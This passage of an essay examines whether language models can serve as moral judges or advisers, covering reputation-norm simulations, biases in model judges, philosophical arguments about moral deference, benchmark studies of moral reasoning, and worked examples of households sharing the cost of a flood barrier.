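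The researchers then simulated 100 agents who adopt that norm completely. In each interaction, a donor can give up 1 unit of payoff so that another agent gains 5. Some agents always help, some never help, and some help only those with a good reputation. Agents tend to copy others with higher payoffs, and occasionally switch strategy at random. The simulation produces a cooperation index, the long-run probability that a donor helps.

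### Working through Image Score

Image Score's rule that helping is good and refusing is bad seems reasonable, but it can spread bad reputations when everyone helps only people with a good reputation. An agent who refuses to help someone with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too. The next donor then refuses to help that agent and also gets a bad reputation.

The simulation includes a 1 per cent chance that an intended donation fails and a 1 per cent chance that an onlooker assigns the wrong reputation. An agent who meets a good person therefore ends up with a good reputation about 98 per cent of the time. One who meets a bad person refuses, and gets a good reputation only by mistake, 1 per cent of the time. If everyone shares the same opinions, the share of good reputations settles where

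share = 0.98 × share + 0.01 × (1 − share)

which gives about 0.34. Two thirds of the agents have a bad name, although all of them follow the same sensible strategy. Under Simple Standing or Stern-Judging, refusing a bad person is good, so 0.99 replaces 0.01 and the share rises to 0.98.

The same equations give the payoff of one agent among others who help only the good, which determines whom the agents will copy.

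| Norm | Helps only the good | Always helps | Never helps | Cooperation index in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern-Judging | 3.88 | 3.77 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| Simple Standing | 3.88 | 3.86 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Image Score | 1.33 | 3.86 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Shunning | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

*Average payoff when an agent is donor once and recipient once.*

Under Image Score, agents who always help earn far more than those who discriminate, so others copy them. But once nearly everyone helps unconditionally, an agent who never helps earns 4.95 while the helpers earn only 3.96, so free-riding spreads. Simple Standing works better, but unconditional helpers earn only 0.02 less than discriminating agents, so they can still become common by chance and let free-riders spread. Stern-Judging gives agents who help a bad person a bad reputation, so unconditional helpers earn about 0.11 less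 and discriminating agents stay in the majority.

### How the models differ, and what prompts do

All the models except Llama 2 7B generally called it good to help a good person and bad to refuse one. Most also approved of helping a person with a bad reputation, but they differed on whether it was bad to refuse one. These models fall between Image Score and Simple Standing, with a cooperation index between 0.5 and 0.75. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to Simple Standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model near Stern-Judging, and its norm sustained the most cooperation. GPT-4o's norm also resembled Simple Standing, but it sustained little cooperation because GPT-4o sometimes approved of refusing a good person.

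That ranking assumes that everyone shares one opinion of each person. When agents hold private opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's norm sustains almost no cooperation. If Ann thinks badly of Ben and refuses to help him, onlookers who think well of him will think badly of Ann, and each disagreement creates more. According to the equations for Stern-Judging, reputations in a population of agents who help only the good then end up half good and half bad. An agent who never helps is as likely to have a good reputation as anyone else, and receives just as much help without giving any. Image Score ignores the recipient's reputation, so these disagreements don't affect it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to Image Score, sustained moderate cooperation under both shared and private opinions.

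Pires and colleagues also tried four other instructions on a smaller set of models. Telling the models that their goal was to maximise cooperation moved all of them towards Image Score. This helps when opinions are private, but when they are shared it would move a model from Simple Standing towards a norm that sustains less cooperation. The models seem to have interpreted the goal as a reason to praise help and condemn refusal, without accounting for the long-run effect. Asking the models whether a judgement clearly rewarded cooperation and discouraged defection made all of them judge refusals more harshly.

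The other two instructions had mixed effects. When asked to imagine being the donor, Phi-4 judged more leniently and Llama 3.1 8B more harshly. When asked what would happen if everyone judged as it did, Llama 3.1 8B labelled every donor bad, including those who had helped a good person.

The simulation assumes that everyone consults the same model and adopts its verdict without question, which real people would not do. The models are also at least a year and a half old. But the experiment shows that a judgement most people would accept, such as blaming anyone who refuses to help, can undermine the cooperation it is meant to encourage.

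### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A learner may query its judge thousands of times, but taking the majority verdict reduces errors only in the kinds of case where the judge is usually right. If a judge gives the right verdict in 70 per cent of independent samples, the majority of 11 samples will be right 92 per cent of the time. If a preference for inaction reduces the judge's accuracy to 30 per cent in some kind of case, taking the majority of 11 reduces it further, to 8 per cent.

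| Source of error | Effect of repeating the same prompt | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Averages out | Repetition |
| Order, labels, "yes" and "no" | Remains | Averaging over balanced wordings, or asking for ratings or written decisions |
| Updates to a hosted model | Remains until the next update | Keeping a fixed copy of the model |
| Names, gender and background | Remains | Exchanging the names and averaging |
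| Preference for inaction | Remains | Making each option the default in turn |
| A norm that suits the wrong setting | Remains | Choosing a different norm |

Pires and colleagues found that nearly all their models judged donors partly by the gender and cultural background implied by the names in the stories. Xu, Zhu and Yan found biases about protected attributes in all nine models they tested, over 50,400 trials. The simulation of reputations averages over such differences. If a model approves of refusals in half of the stories because of the names in them, its norm becomes a 50 per cent chance of approval, just as it would if the model judged at random. In a real population, the model would give the same people the worse verdict every time.

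As the earlier arithmetic on judge error showed, a larger bonus can make up for random mistakes but reinforces consistent ones. Training also turns some random mistakes into consistent ones. A survey such as MoralChoice varies the wording, so a bias towards the first option largely cancels out in the average, but a reward program usually fills in one fixed template. If that template always lists "keep the tokens" before "contribute", a judge that favours the first option will favour free-riding in every round of every game.

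## When should an agent defer to a language model about what is right?

An agent would still need a reason to act on a model's verdict even if a developer removed every bias that researchers have measured, so that the verdict stayed the same whatever the wording, the order of the options or the names in the story.

Philosophers treat this as a question about moral testimony, which means taking someone's word for a moral claim. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions, and asked why relying on it seems wrong when relying on the map doesn't. By deference he means forming and keeping a belief because somebody else holds it. A person who hears advice, sees the reason behind it and believes it for that reason isn't deferring. People can also defer in action alone, as when a man wears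 the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view of his own. A small network trained on a language model judge's scores has no moral beliefs, so it defers only in action, though its designers may defer in belief as well.

Whether an agent should defer also depends on the question. Suppose four households want to build a flood barrier and disagree about who should pay. If they ask a model how high the water will rise, they defer to it about facts, which Howell finds unproblematic. If they already agree that people should contribute according to their ability to pay, and ask what this implies for a family with debts, the model applies values they already hold, which troubles Howell somewhat. He is most troubled when people ask whether ability to pay should matter at all and adopt the model's answer. Wang's learner depended on GPT-3.5 in this last way.

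### The argument for deferring

The case for deference rests on three claims about language models and a principle about advisers:

- Models have absorbed a vast amount of moral testimony from their training text.
- Their verdicts often agree with considered opinion, meaning what people think after reflection.
- An agent can consult them where it can't consult a person.
- An agent should follow an adviser that is right more often than it is.

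Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the reasoning behind the principle the track-record argument. Suppose an agent is right about 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions and a model about 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the model is right 73 per cent of the time, so the agent should always follow the model, and the agent's own opinion never changes what it does. But that opinion still carries information, because when the two agree they are right 86 per cent of the time. An agent that can stop and ask a person can use this difference to decide when to ask.

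Lange treats a reliable system's output as one reason among others, not as a replacement for the user's own reasons. He argues that users should defer to the system unless the question lies outside the area where it has proved reliable, it shows bias or recurring errors, a comparable authority disagrees, or the users know something the system probably didn't consider.

In medicine, a biopsy can later show whether the system or the doctor was right. The 80 per cent is much harder to establish in ethics, because checking an adviser's record requires already knowing the right answers, and someone who knows them seems to have little need for the adviser. Howell replies that a person can test an adviser on questions they judge well and then rely on it for others. This works only if good performance carries over to the other questions, which is doubtful for language models. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*,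 the models diverged from people mainly in contested cases, where an agent would want help.

Enoch (2014) argues in *A Defense Of Moral Deference* that deferring can be right because we have a duty to reduce our risk of doing wrong. His argument depends on the same evidence of reliability. *A plea for moral deference* points out that even Enoch thinks there is something "fishy" about moral deference.

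### How much moral knowledge do models have?

Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) most directly supports the claim about absorbed testimony. They asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, as philosophers had done for *MoReBench*. Lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro included 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, while the same models' ordinary answers to the dilemmas had scored 68 to 72 per cent.

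Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, captured 86 per cent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perhaps this knowledge is common enough in text for small models to learn, or perhaps the judge, another language model, accepted matches too easily. Comparing each list with the philosophers' points for an unrelated dilemma would help to distinguish these explanations, because only generic advice, such as "consider everyone affected", should still match.

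The models also raised points that the philosophers missed, and these outnumbered the points that only the philosophers raised by 2.26 to 1. Most of the surplus concerns how to reason, for example by separating facts from assumptions or admitting uncertainty. If we count only points about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, the models' lead shrinks, with 1,448 points to the philosophers' 1,330. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' extra points may not count as substantive moral considerations.

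### Finding what matters in a messy case

How well a language model agrees with considered opinion depends heavily on how researchers prepare the cases. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models' ethics in *Beyond Verdicts*. They take moral competence to include understanding moral concepts and reasons, and acting accordingly. All but one of the papers tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer. By their count, only the work on Infocom's text adventures had the model pick out what mattered from a raw stream of information. They compare the usual practice to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest.

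Members of the same group ran two experiments on this problem in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025). They asked six models and lay people to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and name any missing information. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs. With 12 published cases, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each case.

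For their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 unpublished cases, removed morally loaded words and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 now did worse than lay people at identifying what mattered, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as them. The researchers' estimates imply a moderate change, although they call the reversal striking. Raters would prefer Claude's answer to the lay answer about 53 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 41 per cent in the second.

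The new cases were messier and less likely to be in the training data, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. GPT-4o also rewrote the cases it was then tested on, which may have helped it. Professional philosophers, added in the second experiment, scored no better than lay people. Either philosophical training doesn't improve this skill, or ordinary raters can't recognise the improvement, in which case their ratings of the models are also poor evidence of moral skill.

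These models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that recent models already show remarkable skill in deciding, for millions of users, which requests to answer and which to deflect. That is good evidence that models can apply a standard in varied circumstances. But because developers train them on which requests to deflect, it is weaker evidence that they could choose a standard well.

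A program can consult a language model thousands of times, even when no person is available. But this availability supports deference only if the alternatives are worse. An agent might instead follow a hand-written rule, wait, or choose an action that it can undo later. Availability matters most when delay would do harm, such as when someone is drowning.

### A prediction of what people would say

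A model that has learned moral judgements from labelled examples predicts the label that people would give. Snoswell and colleagues cite Talat and colleagues (2022) for the objection that the crowd-workers who supply the labels don't represent everyone the judgements affect. A larger and fairer sample would meet that objection, but it would still measure opinion. Kilov and colleagues compare such a model to a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions, which would reproduce common mistakes such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

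Combining opinions can also produce a position that nobody holds. Suppose three neighbours agree that Vera should pay extra for the barrier if and only if she can easily afford it and ability to pay is a fair basis for sharing costs.

| Neighbour | Can she easily afford it? | Is ability to pay a fair basis? | Should she pay extra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sam | Yes | No | No |
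| Tariq | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each neighbour is consistent, but a model that correctly predicts the majority on every question contradicts itself.

A defender of deference can reply that human advisers also learned their morality from other people, and that widespread agreement is evidence. If people are right more often than not and form their views independently, a majority is more reliable than one person. This reply is good when both conditions hold, but majorities have accepted slavery, and people who copy each other's opinions provide less evidence than the same number of people judging independently.

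### Verdicts without understanding

*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys explanations of what might be wrong with trusting moral testimony. One is that people should form moral judgements through moral understanding, which involves grasping why something is right or wrong. Another is that trusting testimony damages their character. A household that pays because of a model's advice may do the right thing but be unable to explain why to the neighbours, or to work out what to do when circumstances change.

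*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) replies that the value of understanding gives us reason to want more than testimony, but not to refuse to rely on it. Someone can follow good advice now and try to understand it later. Howell also grants that young children have to defer to become moral agents. On his view, the fault usually lies in the person who needs to defer, and the act of deferring may still be right. The objection is therefore weak against a small learning network, which has no character to damage, but stronger against designers who can't say why their agent should act as it does.

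*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current models lack moral competence if the term requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that an argument can be valid whoever produced it. A reader who checks the argument doesn't need to know whether its author cared. But that defence doesn't apply when the model outputs only a score, because there is no argument to check. Even when a model gives reasons, they may not be what produced the verdict, and Snoswell and colleagues found no test of this in the 69 papers they reviewed.

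### What a moral assistant should do

Galatolo and colleagues describe three designs for an artificial moral assistant. It could decide for people, but this requires choosing a moral theory on their behalf and may leave them out of practice at moral reasoning. It could apply principles that the user supplies, but it may simply repeat the user's views, including bad ones. They favour a third design, a Socratic assistant, which helps people deliberate by setting out moral considerations and reasons.

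In Galatolo and colleagues' framework, the assistant first lists the possible actions and their likely consequences. Second, it turns abstract values into precepts for the situation, for example by asking what loyalty requires of a doctor whose patient wants to die. Third, it checks whether each consequence satisfies or breaks each precept. Galatolo and colleagues call the second step abductive, because the assistant has to propose a precept that would explain what loyalty amounts to in this situation. The third step is deductive.

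In tests of the last two steps, 18 open models first judged arguments that GPT-4o models had written and people had rated. The models then wrote their own arguments, which a trained classifier graded.

| Model | Judging: values to precepts (%) | Judging: precepts to consequences (%) | Writing: values to precepts (%) | Writing: precepts to consequences (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
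| Qwen 2.5 32B | 39.4 | 70.7 | 70.1 | 96.7 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.2 | 66.9 | 80.4 | 98.1 | 61.9 |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 29.3 | 62.4 | 54.2 | 92.9 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.8 | 69.2 | 47.2 | 89.7 | 46.5 |

Galatolo and colleagues conclude that models are worse at abductive reasoning. The judging scores exaggerate the difference, because the models chose among five labels for precepts and two for consequences, so random guesses would score about 20 per cent on precepts and 50 per cent on consequences. The writing scores are better evidence, since the classifier used two labels for each step. But the classifier agreed with the human ratings only 75 per cent of the time, so a score of 98 per cent doesn't show that 98 per cent of the arguments were sound.

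### Can a related model check the work?

The classifier and the top-ranked model were both versions of Qwen 2.5, but the results in the table are evidence against favouritism. Gemma scored higher on the writing tasks that the classifier graded, while Qwen did better on the tasks that people had labelled. The overall score also subtracts a penalty for the size of a model's errors in judging precepts. Without that penalty, Gemma would lead by 68.9 to 67.8.

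So a shared origin doesn't guarantee a biased grade. But two models trained on similar text and tuned in similar ways may share a blind spot, and then their agreement is no evidence that either is right. Zhu and Lazar's work shows how hard it is to rule this out. GPT-5.4 checked the philosophers' 11,450 criteria and proposed rewrites of those it found too specific. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the rewrites, and together they changed 44 per cent of the criteria. The average score of 13 models, including those two, then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

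Zhu and Lazar infer that the philosophers' wording had hidden the models' ability. *MoReBench*'s own instructions give this some support, since they asked for general criteria. But Zhu and Lazar also report that the human criteria often required an answer to explain how a consideration affected the overall reasoning, not just mention it. Some philosophers would say that moral reasoning consists of such explanation. If the rewriting removed these requirements, scores would rise even if the models reasoned badly. As an independent check, philosophers could compare the old and new criteria without knowing which is which.

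### When everyone asks the same model

Suppose four players each consult an adviser that is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If they use separate advisers whose errors are independent, all four are wrong in 0.16 per cent of cases. If they share one adviser that gives them all the same answer, all four are wrong in 20 per cent of cases. The average number of mistaken players is 0.8 either way, but when a shared adviser is wrong, no one in the group is left to object. Lange adds that people may not notice the need for correction, because AI systems rarely show the hesitation that can reveal a human expert's failure.

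A common standard also has advantages. In the reputation simulations by Pires and colleagues, the norm that worked best when opinions were shared failed when they were private. If four households each follow a different adviser about the barrier, they may never build it. But people can agree on a rule without giving one model sole authority to interpret it. The households could adopt a formula together and let different people or models check how it applies.

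### What would make the model right?

Suppose the barrier costs 40 tokens and protects every household, whoever pays. Whether a model can be right about the barrier, and how anyone could tell, depends on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what makes them true.

| Household | Savings | Loss prevented | Equal shares | By savings | By loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 20 | 40 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
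| Sam | 30 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Tariq | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Vera | 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 |

A moral realist thinks that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If fairness requires payment by savings, a model that recommends equal shares is wrong, even if it correctly predicted that all four households would vote for that split. Realism allows for moral experts, so deference is possible in principle. But nobody can check a model's verdict against the moral facts directly, so the evidence that it is reliable has to come from the quality of its reasons and its record on questions that we can already answer with confidence.

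A relativist thinks that moral claims are true relative to the standards of a person or community. If the households on the street have always split costs equally, and that practice is the relevant standard, a model's answer that Rosa should pay 10 is correct. Predicting labels comes closest to being enough on this view, provided the labels come from the right people, so Talat's objection is especially strong here. But these households disagree. A relativist model can label payment by savings fair by Rosa's standard and unfair by Vera's, but it has no neutral standard for choosing between them. A designer who turns one of the answers into a reward makes that choice.

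Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, so the model must compare people's objections. A model could correctly predict that three households might vote to make Vera pay all 40 tokens, but Vera could reasonably reject that arrangement. Rosa can object to basing payments on the loss prevented, because that would take all her savings, and Vera can object to basing them on savings, because she would pay 20 tokens to avoid a loss of 10.

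A model might suggest that Tariq and Vera each pay 10, the most either stands to lose, and that Rosa and Sam split the rest in proportion to their savings, paying 8 and 12. This answers both objections, but Sam can complain that he pays more than two richer neighbours. The suggestion is right only if his complaint is weaker than the complaints against every alternative, and a survey cannot establish whether it is.

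Snoswell and colleagues propose a test for cases like this, where reasonable people disagree. Drawing on John Rawls, they require an agent to reach verdicts within an acceptable range, justify them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike and make only reasonable mistakes. A model could pass by recommending any of several divisions of the cost, as long as it ruled out charging everything to Vera and gave the same answer when the households' names were swapped. A realist could accept this as a practical test and still hold that one of the permitted answers may be wrong.

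### Three roles for the model

| Role | What the model must get right | Who could catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the reward | Which acts are better, and by how much, in every situation the learner reaches | The designer, by testing the trained agent |
| Advising case by case | The verdict in this case, and whether it has enough information | Whoever asked, before acting |
| Raising considerations | The relevant points, with none of importance left out | The person deciding, if they notice the gap |

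The model's task is hardest when it sets the reward, because it has to find the relevant facts in whatever description the program supplies. Several models did this badly in Kilov and colleagues' second experiment. The learner can't judge when not to defer, so a programmer has to build Lange's conditions into the training. In doubtful cases, the program should skip the update or refer the case to a person. If it only drops the moral reward, the learner is still trained on its own payoff, which in the four-player public goods game favours keeping the tokens by 6.

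An adviser for single cases can do less damage, because somebody can reject a bad answer before acting on it. It should also know when to ask for more information, an ability that only three of the 69 surveyed papers tested. But people are a weak check on bad advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy but were equally persuaded by a language model in everyday dilemmas. The quality of the model's earlier advice made no difference. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons could make it less persuasive. Many users would therefore probably accept mistaken advice that sounds sensible.

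A model that only raises considerations doesn't have to settle which theory is right, or how much Vera's complaint weighs against Sam's. Zhu and Lazar's evidence supports this role, because the models covered more of the philosophers' points when asked for a list than when asked to analyse the case. But omissions can still affect the decision. If the list leaves out that Rosa would lose all her savings, payment by loss prevented looks much fairer than it is, and a reader who doesn't know Rosa has no way to notice the omission.

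A small learning network can't weigh a list of considerations, so its designer can do this before training. The designer can ask a language model for objections to a proposed reward, decide which are sound, and write the reward by hand. If one objection is about what the rule would do to Rosa, the designer might cap each contribution at half a household's savings. The agent then follows a rule that a person has chosen and can defend to the four households.
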